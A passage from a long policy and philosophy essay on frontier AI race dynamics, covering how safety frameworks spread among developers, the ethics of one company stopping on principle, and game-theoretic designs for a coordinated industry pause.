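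This works less well as safeguards become more expensive, because Anthropic can't show its rivals that a safeguard is affordable if it can't pay for it. For example, RAND's highest level of security, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is not currently possible, according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

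A careful company may also attract customers and staff. Anthropic's growth suggests that a developer can take costly precautions and still do very well, but its customers may have chosen Claude because it was good at their work. The main evidence about staff is Amodei's account of recruits who preferred Anthropic for its practices, and he has an obvious interest in telling it.

### How safety frameworks spread

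Anthropic's strongest claim to have influenced its rivals is that they adopted safety frameworks after it did. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, hoping that it would be a prototype for other companies and might inform regulators. OpenAI published a framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-chaired by South Korea and Britain, leading developers promised to write their own frameworks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, traces that promise to the three existing frameworks.

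*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework as of September 2024. By November 2025, at least twelve had published or announced one, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then began to require frontier developers to publish such documents.

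Many people outside Anthropic give it some of the credit for other companies' frameworks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Even *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a post that accuses Anthropic of presenting its policy misleadingly, calls the policy a likely "substantial catalyst" for later ones.

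But Anthropic wasn't the only one pushing for written safety policies. METR played a crucial role in popularising them, according to *A Grading Rubric*. Companies also issued statements about their safety policies for the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, which took place less than two months after Anthropic published its framework. The largest developers would probably have written some kind of safety policy anyway.

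In the year after Anthropic published its framework, only three other companies produced one. Most of the rest did so after promising governments a framework by a fixed date. This timing suggests that Anthropic and METR supplied much of the design, while the summit supplied much of the pressure. Without Anthropic, companies would probably have written their frameworks later and made them less demanding, but it is hard to believe that they would never have written any.

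The companies also copied selectively. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero. So most companies copied Anthropic's type of document but not the post Anthropic had created to oversee it. The scores measure what companies wrote, which might be more or less than what they do.

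Rivals can also copy a decision to weaken a commitment. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adopting the Risk Reports and public goals that came with the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he hopes other companies will make similar changes because he believes such changes reduce the risk. If Anthropic takes credit for the frameworks its rivals adopted, it should also accept some blame if they now weaken them.

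### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. They had until the next summit, in France in early 2025, to publish their thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*.

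It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven frameworks, one of them only a draft from xAI. A later version removes Nvidia from the missing companies, leaving eight of the twenty signatories. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise to publish one, including all three Chinese signatories it names.

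The American companies at the frontier all published, so the commitments reached the developers that mattered most in 2024. The gap among Chinese developers has become more serious since then. One of Zhipu AI's GLM models later built working exploits for Firefox in a controlled test.

The promise not to build a model whose risks are intolerable is much harder to check, because each company decides what is intolerable. All twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many of the companies' thresholds use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable definition. Most companies also write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing, so an outsider cannot tell whether they have kept their word.

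Anthropic's policy now makes an exception for a company with careless rivals, which the Seoul promise does not. Anthropic could answer that it has changed its view of which risks are intolerable when other developers carry on. The wording of the promise may allow this, but few people who read it in 2024 would have expected that interpretation.

Earlier voluntary promises had a mixed record too. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which companies did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Part of the difference may be that customers can see labels but not how well a company guards its files.

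### Do safety-minded developers speed up the race?

A careful company that builds strong models is also a strong competitor. Anthropic acknowledged this danger in 2023, writing that it had to keep safety research from hastening the release of dangerous technology.

The clearest case predates Anthropic. In 2019, several of its future founders, then at OpenAI, worked out scaling laws, which showed that models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. The same team then led the training of GPT-3. Anthropic says the team had a safety motive as well as a technical one, because it would be easier to experiment with teaching human values to AI that could read and write. But the work also gave every developer a reason to spend more on bigger models.

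In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they prefer. This makes models better behaved and therefore easier to sell. In 2023 Anthropic noted that people in AI safety still argued over whether developing the technique "really" counted as safety research.

Nobody can say how much sooner the race started because of this work. The computing power used for the largest models had already been growing about tenfold a year, so another team would probably have found the same laws, perhaps not much later.

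Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the commercial race began without Anthropic. Withholding Claude may have delayed the race by some months, but it could not prevent it.

Merely competing also tends to draw a company towards the front. In a 2023 discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a reader relayed an employee's remark that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front, so that its research was relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid accelerating the race. This account is second-hand, and the aim may never have been company policy. In November 2026, Anthropic alone ranked first on Epoch AI's index.

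To justify its presence, a careful company must reduce other developers' risk enough to offset the risk it adds. In the earlier example, three developers with a 2% risk each had a combined 5.9% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful fourth developer with a 1% risk would raise this to 6.8%. To bring the total back to 5.9%, the newcomer must get each of the other three to cut its risk by about a sixth, to 1.67%. If the extra competition first pushed their risks up to 2.5%, the newcomer would have to get them to cut those higher risks by a third.

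The real figures are unknown, and the newcomer would do less harm if it took the place of a careless company. But the calculation shows why a developer can't justify its presence just by being safer than its rivals. It also has to make them safer, by enough to offset the danger it adds and any haste it causes.

Leaving the race also gets harder as a developer succeeds. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that his company was winning the race he wanted to slow, while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. With shareholders and more than $200 billion in computing contracts, the company has far more to lose by stopping than it did when it held Claude back in 2022.

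### How would anyone know that the strategy had failed?

A developer can easily claim to have influenced its rivals, because they rarely explain why they changed. In June, Amodei wrote that it was encouraging to see other companies come to agree with positions Anthropic had long advocated. Some may have listened to Anthropic, while others may have reacted to public anger or to the same evidence. A change is easier to attribute when a rival adopts a specific measure soon after another company commits to it, as OpenAI did with embedded evaluators in September.

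Anthropic assessed its own strategy in February and reported failures as well as successes. It had hoped that a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the tests were too ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models became available before such studies finished. Governments moved slowly and cared more about competitiveness than Anthropic had hoped.

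Anthropic responded by changing its policy. It did not say what result would have convinced it that staying in the race was a mistake.

Developers have named conditions under which they would stop, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter. In 2023, Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make advanced AI safe. Anthropic's role would then be to prove this and raise the alarm, so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such AI. In November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

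The evidence for that belief may come too late. Anthropic warned in 2023 that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems existed, and concluded that it should act as if it might be in a bad scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not. The November condition reverses this burden of proof, because the company carries on until it is convinced that safety is impossible.

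None of these conditions concerns influence, either. Anthropic could fail to make its rivals more careful and still have no stated reason to leave the race. It could fix this by naming a result and a date, for example that by the end of 2027 at least two rivals will have adopted an expensive safeguard that no law required.

### Influence when governments write the rules

A defender of staying in the race can reply that it is too early to judge, because a developer's influence may matter most when governments write binding rules. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this time has come. He writes that until recently only transparency laws seemed possible, and that Anthropic helped pass them in California, New York and Illinois. By June, he says, clear evidence of AI's risks, the first signs of its economic effects and a public backlash had made policymakers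 unusually willing to act.

He proposes rules modelled on those for aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the same month, OpenAI argues that elected governments, not any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* contrasted this with Anthropic's wish for the leading companies to agree on a way to pause together. Yet OpenAI would give the government less power over individual models than Amodei would. Under its proposal, a federal centre would have to test the most capable models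 before release, but it could only recommend changes. If the centre did not finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Political leaders heard from both companies. OpenAI published its proposal the day after a White House executive order on AI, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France. A company that had left the race in 2024 would probably not have been there.

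Developers also know things that lawmakers need to know. Drawing on experience with Anthropic's own framework, Amodei warns that a fixed list of requirements can lead a company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that matter little, while the list omits some of the biggest risks. An outside expert might guess this but could not report it firsthand.

But governments listen to these companies because they build the most powerful models, and they would listen to a careless developer with an equally good model too. The companies also profit from the rules they help to write. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Critics can make that accusation even if the rules are good, so a frontier developer is a less persuasive advocate than its expertise would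 suggest.

Amodei's best evidence that policymakers should act was Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that showed how well AI could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Anthropic's place at the frontier therefore helped create the opening for policy action, but it did so by building the kind of system it was warning about. Leads were also so short that a rival would probably have alarmed the same people within months.

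A company can always say that its influence will matter most later, so this defence of staying in the race needs a test it could fail. The dispute over whether the government should be able to block model releases may provide one. In June, Amodei wanted the government to have that power and OpenAI did not. If Congress grants it after Anthropic has spent money and risked its credibility campaigning for it, that will be better evidence of influence than another company publishing a framework.

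## Is it pointless to stop on principle if others continue?

Suppose one of six frontier developers decides that its work is too dangerous and permanently stops training new models. A critic could say that the company has kept its principles but lost its influence and left the danger unchanged, so stopping has done nothing except ease its staff's consciences.

The influence a company loses by stopping depends on what it could have achieved by staying in the race. The claim that stopping leaves the danger unchanged usually rests on an older argument that people also use to defend making weapons: if I don't do it, someone else will.

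### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). His main example is a scientist who thinks his country should not develop chemical weapons but takes a job developing them, because somebody else would take it if he refused. Glover accepts that the scientist may be right that somebody else would. But he is troubled by how much the argument would excuse, since a contract killer or a police torturer could usually say the same.

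If six developers are racing to build AI, each could truthfully say that the other five would continue if it stopped. If this excuses one developer, it excuses all six, and nobody is to blame for a danger they created together. And if each company continues only because it expects the others to, the excuse is true only because they all believe it.

This is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it doesn't show that one company would reduce the danger by stopping. The familiar reply, "What if everyone did that?", doesn't show it either. Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question must describe the situation fully. It then becomes "What if everyone took such a job when an equally qualified person would otherwise take it?", and the answer is again that nothing would change. Acting on a version that leaves out what other people will do can be dangerous. A country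 might disarm because all countries should, and a neighbour that kept its weapons might then destroy it.

The effect of stopping alone depends on how completely rivals would replace the developer that stopped. If six developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 11.4%. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, that chance falls to 9.6%. For it to return to 11.4%, the customers, staff and chips that the company gives up must raise the risk at each of the other five by a fifth, to 2.4%. That could happen, but if the increase is smaller, the overall risk is still lower than before.

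The replacement could also be worse than the one who stopped. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and badly needs work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes such research, but the colleague points out that refusing won't close the laboratory and that the next candidate would probably pursue the work with greater zeal.

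A utilitarian, who judges acts by their good and bad consequences, would normally tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that this is right, because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of class notes from Pomona College, calls the doctrine he rejects "negative responsibility", which makes people answerable even for what others do. On Williams's view, a developer could refuse to build a model it considered dangerous without first proving that the refusal would make the world safer.

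George is also easier to replace than a company. If he refuses the job, the laboratory hires someone else and carries on, whereas a developer that stops takes a whole laboratory out of the race. The argument that someone else will do the work anyway is therefore much stronger for an ordinary engineer deciding whether to resign than for the firm that employs her.

Glover thinks that Williams gives personal integrity too much weight. He discusses a principle he takes from the Soviet dissident writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world, but not through me. Glover objects that people who live by this rule keep their own hands clean, but others will probably suffer for it. If more reckless rivals took over the company's resources and each rival's risk of causing a catastrophe rose to 2.5%, the overall chance of a catastrophe would be 11.9%, higher than if the company had stayed.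 Glover argues that we can admire people who refuse in such a case and still think they made the wrong decision.

### Is one developer's share too small to matter?

A developer might also admit that it adds to the danger but say that it adds too little to matter. Glover replies with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has made a noticeable difference to anyone. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

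The philosopher Derek Parfit separates contributions that count from those that don't. In an example from *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, wounded men lie thirsty in the desert, and each of many people can add a pint of water to a cart bound for them. One pint gives each man only a drop more, but Parfit thinks everyone ought to add theirs because the drops add up. If the cart is already full, another pint spills, and nobody has a reason to pour it in.

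The risk of accidents and misuse is like the cart with room to spare, because each developer adds some danger however many others there are. Dividing the 11.4% equally among six developers gives each 1.9 percentage points, and removing one developer lowers the total by almost as much, 1.8 points. The risk that somebody will build an uncontrollable system first is more like the full cart. If any of five rivals would build it at about the same time, stopping alone prevents nothing, even though a developer's equal share of the blame is still a sixth.

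Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of others, but calls his three main arguments for that view highly questionable. Parfit himself mentions one doubt, about whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing. That dispute matters little here, because a developer adds a small chance of a harm that everybody would notice.

A small chance of making a difference counts, even when one developer's choice seems not to matter. Parfit argues that if trying can do no harm, the slightest chance that enough others will also try is reason enough to try. Stopping does have downsides, so a developer has to weigh them against that chance. Suppose a joint stop would cut the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and one developer's decision to stop makes a joint stop 1 point more likely. That decision cuts the chance of catastrophe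 by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, this saves 500 lives on average. A company therefore can't excuse itself as too small to matter, but a developer that stays in the race can make the same calculation about its chance of winning a good law, so the arithmetic doesn't favour stopping over staying.

### Is taking part wrong in itself?

Many people would say that complicity, or joining in a harmful enterprise, is wrong even if one's own part changes nothing. Parfit tests this idea with a case in which two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither gunman has shortened the victim's life, because the other shot would have killed him anyway.

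In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit held that each gunman acts wrongly because of what the two do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports an objection by another philosopher, Eggleston, that this commits Parfit to accepting that mere participation can matter morally. By 1988, Parfit had changed his mind. He now thought that the gunmen together act wrongly, because the victim would have lived if both had held their fire, but that this does not make either man's act wrong when judged by its actual results. The blame each man deserves depends on what he intended. If neither knew about the other, each attempted murder and deserves blame for it.

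The AI race is most like the case in which each man fires only because he expects the other to. Parfit says that if the men had agreed on this beforehand, each acted wrongly by agreeing, because it made the other's shot likely. Frontier developers can have this effect on one another without a secret agreement. A company that announces it will keep going as long as its rivals do is telling them to expect a race. In Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, participants were more likely to play unsafely just after their opponent had done so.

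For a consequentialist, taking part is wrong if it adds to the harm or encourages others to add to it, whether or not others take part too. Parfit imagines torturers whose machines each add an unnoticeable amount of pain, and an innocent nephew who tries one on a day when everyone else is on holiday. The nephew causes as much pain as any torturer does on a working day, and Parfit thinks he acts just as wrongly. Likewise, a developer can't excuse the danger it adds by pointing to other developers. But if it adds no danger, either directly or through its effect on rivals, a consequentialist has no objection to its taking part.

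Some people object on grounds of fairness instead. Lyons asks what each person should do if eight people offer to push a car uphill and only six are needed. Glover answers that holding back is unfair because it makes the others push harder, whereas not voting isn't unfair because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) points out that people who care about fairness may think it bad to leave the work to others even when this burdens nobody. On either view, the complaint depends on some people already doing their part. It applies to a developer that races while its rivals pause, but has much less force when every developer is racing.

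Someone who believes that taking part in the AI race is wrong in itself has a reason to stop that doesn't depend on results. That reason still holds even if stopping changes nothing, though people harmed by a more reckless replacement could fairly complain.

### What a refusal can change later

Glover himself answers the weapons scientist by looking at the other effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses on principle can do useful research instead, make weapons work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. The other candidates, if they had missed out on the job, would probably have done none of this and just complained about the lack of work in science.

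Williams considers such effects too weak to matter in George's case, because George is not a public figure and other chemists have probably made up their minds already. That may be true of George, but a frontier developer is far more visible. If one stopped, its sacrifice would give legislators evidence that it meant its warnings. It would also have met David Sacks's challenge to slow down without waiting for the government, so opponents would find it harder to dismiss its proposals as an attempt to win rules that favour it.

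Such effects can also reinforce themselves, in what Glover calls a spiral. When fewer people buy a currency, confidence in it falls, so even fewer people buy it. Restraint might spread similarly if each company that stopped made it easier for the next to stop. But Glover warns that people can rarely tell where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow. He also concedes that side effects can favour taking the job, for instance if the scientist is obscure, has a large family to support and is unlikely to find other work.

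### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked on the Manhattan Project. He feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first, and thought the Allies needed their own to deter Hitler from using it. Towards the end of 1944, he learned that the Germans had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned because his presence "was no longer justified", as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

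Rotblat's departure did not stop the United States from using the bomb on Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. According to Digital Commonwealth, the authorities nearly prevented him from leaving and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone. His departure could therefore hardly start a debate at Los Alamos. His mentor, James Chadwick, saw a thick file containing accusations that he was a spy, according to *Rotblat* (2009), on a blog about the history of the Pugwash movement. Rotblat first publicly explained his reasons about forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

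After Hiroshima, Joseph Rotblat set out to educate the public about nuclear weapons and campaigned for international control of nuclear energy, Portside reports. He also helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1995 he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts against nuclear arms.

It is hard to say how much of this Rotblat owed to having left. Scientists who stayed at Los Alamos until the end of the war also campaigned against nuclear weapons afterwards. Leaving spared him the charge of hypocrisy that Glover describes, but he couldn't use this advantage until the war ended, and he then had to work for decades. The prize came 51 years after he left. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years may not have that long.

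Rotblat joined because of a rival and left once he knew that the rival had given up. His example supports checking whether one's reason for racing still holds, rather than refusing to race regardless of what others do.

### People who refuse and people who join

Few people in the AI debate call for one company to stop while the rest carry on. The Statement on Superintelligence, which several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking for a joint slowdown. Many of these employees evidently think they can call for industry-wide restraint without resigning.

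At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, to help Anthropic design Claude's character, despite grave worries about the company. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that the technology companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe, and that the benefits don't currently justify the risk. He supports the right kind of global ban, but had not signed the statement because he was unsure what sort of public support it should require.

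Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or publishing safety research. This weakens the claim that a developer loses its influence when it stops. The company could keep its researchers, reputation and existing models for some time, although it might struggle to afford this once customers moved to newer models elsewhere.

Carlsmith says he will try to arrange his life so that he can afford to leave, but he has also accepted Anthropic shares. Readers of his post objected that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if the answer is no. He agrees this is a conflict. He kept the shares partly for what he could donate and partly for his and his family's security, and says he may give them up later.

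Money also affects how people hear a warning. One reader of the post argued that anyone speaking to the public should be as free of financial ties as possible, because many people already believe that companies talk about extinction to promote their products. The same reader suggested that inside a company, a colleague who would also lose money may be more persuasive. So resigning probably suits people who want to reach the public, while those who want to change a company's decisions may do better to stay.

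There is little evidence about the effects of AI resignations. After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Infobae pointed out in its headline that he had written the same thing as a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. The comparison drew attention to the resignation, but Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, so it is unclear whether the researcher influenced him.

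In an interview that a reader quotes in a comment on Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework, described when he personally would stop. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would refuse to be part of it. If he could not tell, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. Announcing a pause might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

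A company can't know in advance how others will react if it stops, but it may not have to choose between leaving for good and carrying on as before. Parfit describes ten miners trapped together in one of two shafts, with floodwater rising. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second, and closing the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Since nobody knows where the men are, the rescuers should close the third gate, even though one of the other two would save all ten. A developer that doesn't know whether anyone would follow it might similarly prefer a limited pause, long enough for people to take seriously and short enough for the developer to recover if they don't.

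### When stopping changes nothing

Stopping on principle is pointless if close rivals take over everything the company gives up, nobody hears why it stopped, and its example can't help bring about a later agreement. In 2026, the leading developers were so close together that one of them could do little by itself to delay self-improving AI. But a developer that stopped and explained why would have had a large audience, and governments were already discussing rules for the industry. A company that stopped quietly would have chosen to give up most of that advantage, whereas Rotblat had to keep quiet. Even a quiet stop would have prevented the danger from the models the company would otherwise have trained.

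Stopping can also do harm if the rivals that take over are more reckless. In the example with six developers, such rivals raised the chance of catastrophe from 11.4% to 11.9%. If a joint stop would cut that chance by 5 percentage points, the company's departure would have to make a joint stop nearly 10 percentage points more likely to offset that increase.

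## What must a common standard contain to replace individual restraint?

A developer that slows down alone falls behind rivals that don't. If a rule slows them all equally, each still loses time and revenue, but none falls behind the others. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave this as a reason for wanting common standards.

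Anthropic's waiting periods suggest how much difference a common rule could make. The company waits 14 days before using a new model to build the next, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, a gap Reuters noted (cited in Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). There may be other reasons for the gap, since Amodei presents his company's measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. But it is what we would expect if a company is willing to wait longer when its rivals have to wait too.

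A common rule removes the penalty for restraint only if it meets four requirements:

- Coverage: it applies to every developer that could take the lead while the others hold back.
- Trigger: it states when developers must slow down and when they may speed up again.
- Verification: outsiders can check that developers obey it.
- Sanction: breaking it costs a developer more than it gains.

The longer the slowdown lasts, the more developers the rule must cover. A six-week joint pause can leave out developers more than six weeks behind the frontier, but a year-long pause would also have to cover the makers of open-weight models, the best of which were only six or seven months behind in hacking in October 2026. Diario TI reports that Amodei would exempt smaller companies from his proposed law. This is harmless as long as the exemption ends when a company gets close to the frontier.

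### Rules that leave the race at full speed

A practice standard could meet all four requirements without slowing anyone down. Suppose a developer's payoff is 0 if it races along with its rivals and −10 if it slows down alone. A new security rule that lowers every developer's payoff by 1, whether it races or not, changes these payoffs to −1 and −11. Slowing down alone still leaves a developer 10 worse off than racing.

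The rule may well make the race safer, but it can also make racing more attractive. In the earlier stag hunt between two developers, the chance of disaster was 5% if both slowed down, 50% if one raced and 70% if both did. Suppose better safeguards cut the last two figures to 25% and 40%. If both developers were already racing, the chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. But the game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the other does. Two developers that had been holding back because they trusted each other would therefore both race, and the chance of disaster would rise from 5% to 40%.

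Frontier developers are mostly racing already, so this is a poor reason to reject safeguards and a better reason to add a pace limit to them.

Some practice standards cost a developer more the faster it builds models. Amodei wants companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally. A company that builds twice as many models would therefore need twice as many assessments, but it could maintain its speed by hiring more assessors.

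### A contract for five developers

Suppose five developers are racing, and each now has an expected payoff of 0. A developer that slows down while any rival races loses 10. If all five slow down, each gains 12 from the lower risk and loses 2 from delayed revenue, for a net gain of 10.

Without a contract, a developer that slows down is betting that four other companies will too. Even if it had nothing to gain by racing while the others held back, it should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all four will. If their decisions are independent, it has to be about 84% sure of each one.

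A contract that binds nobody until all five developers have signed removes this gamble. If anyone refuses, the race continues and the signers get 0. If all five sign, each gets 10. A developer therefore can't lose by signing, however little it trusts the others. Economists call this an assurance contract. Some crowdfunding sites use the same method, taking people's money only if pledges reach a target. The slowdown also starts for everyone at once, when the last developer signs, so no developer has to wait for the others to stop first.

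The drawback is that each developer gets a veto. If each is 90% likely to sign, and they decide independently, there is only a 59% chance that all five will. A developer could also demand payment for its signature, because the other four stand to gain 40 between them. A developer that expects to win the race might refuse to sign no matter how much it was offered.

If a contract took effect once four of the five developers signed, no single developer could veto it, but the four signers would each lose 10 if the fifth kept racing. The loss would be smaller if the fifth was far behind, so the parties could leave out developers too far back to matter and let signers withdraw if one of those developers came within an agreed distance of them.

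### What it takes to deter cheating

The contract makes signing safe, but a developer might sign and then break it. Suppose a developer gets 25 by racing in secret while the other four slow down, which is 15 more than it would get by complying. To deter this, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 15.

| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters cheating |
|---|---|
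| 90% | 16.7 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 20% | 75 |
| 10% | 150 |

A larger fine may not make up for weak checks, because inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly punish 5% of the developers that comply, the deterrent depends on how much more likely cheaters are to be punished than honest developers. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty needed to deter cheating rises from 30 to 33.3, which honest developers can tolerate. With a 10% chance, it rises from 150 to 300. An honest developer would then expect to lose 15 to mistaken fines, more than the 10 it gains from the agreement, so nobody would sign.

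Fast detection can replace a fine. If the other four find out early enough to resume racing before the cheat has gained anything, the cheat ends up with 0, and a 60% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Late detection makes cheating more attractive, which is why hidden progress can undermine pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Fines also fail to deter a developer that believes the first self-improving system will decide the race permanently, because winning would be worth more than any fine the company could pay. A sanction has to take away the lead such a developer would gain by breaking the standard. Amodei would let regulators block the release, training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies that rent out computing power could also cut off a developer that broke a pause.

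Liability for damage is a weaker deterrent, since a developer that races in secret owes nothing unless it causes an accident. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable even if they comply with every regulation, but he doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

### Four versions of a joint pause

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the plan in *Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 GovAI paper by Alaga and Schuett, as the most developed one for a joint pause. The plan has five steps and is triggered when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or developing biological weapons.

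1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and take the same steps with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the test it failed.

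Developers would also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They can't do this with open-weight models, so Alaga and Schuett would not let participants release the weights of frontier models.

The paper describes four versions, which differ in who makes the decisions.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
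| Public pressure | Developers or outsiders | Only whistleblowers and the public | Each developer for itself |
| Mutual agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Law | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

In the first version, developers publish their test results before releasing a model, and outsiders press them to pause if the results look bad. This needs no contract or law, but a developer can keep poor results to itself or choose tests that its model will pass. Public attention may also fade. The pauses of 2026 were closest to this version. The attack on Hugging Face was public knowledge, but no other developer had to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume after its September pause. Alaga and Schuett prefer each of the other three versions to this one.

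Under a mutual agreement, developers sign a contract to commission outside tests, tell one another about failures and pause together. An independent arbitrator settles disputes. The contract fails if a developer would rather pay the penalty and keep training, since courts can rarely force a company to do what it promised. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, could instead make pausing a condition of membership.

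Each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests every participant's models, tells the others when one fails and gives permission to resume. This makes the tests consistent, and no developer judges itself. Alaga and Schuett consider this version close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is achievable. But companies may not trust one organisation with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars, and the auditor has no power over a developer that never signs.

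A law can bind developers that would not sign a voluntary standard, and it is the only kind of common standard that gives a democratically accountable body a part in the decision. It also takes the longest to put in place. Developers may lobby to weaken it, and a government that wants its companies to win the race may tell the regulator to enforce it leniently.

All four versions depend on a definition of failure, but the paper leaves open both that definition and which models count as "similar". If five developers' models count as similar, so that one failure stops them all, and each developer has an independent 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, the chance of at least one joint pause that year is 41%. This gives every developer a reason to help its rivals with safety, which Alaga and Schuett count as an advantage, but also a reason to ask for easier tests.

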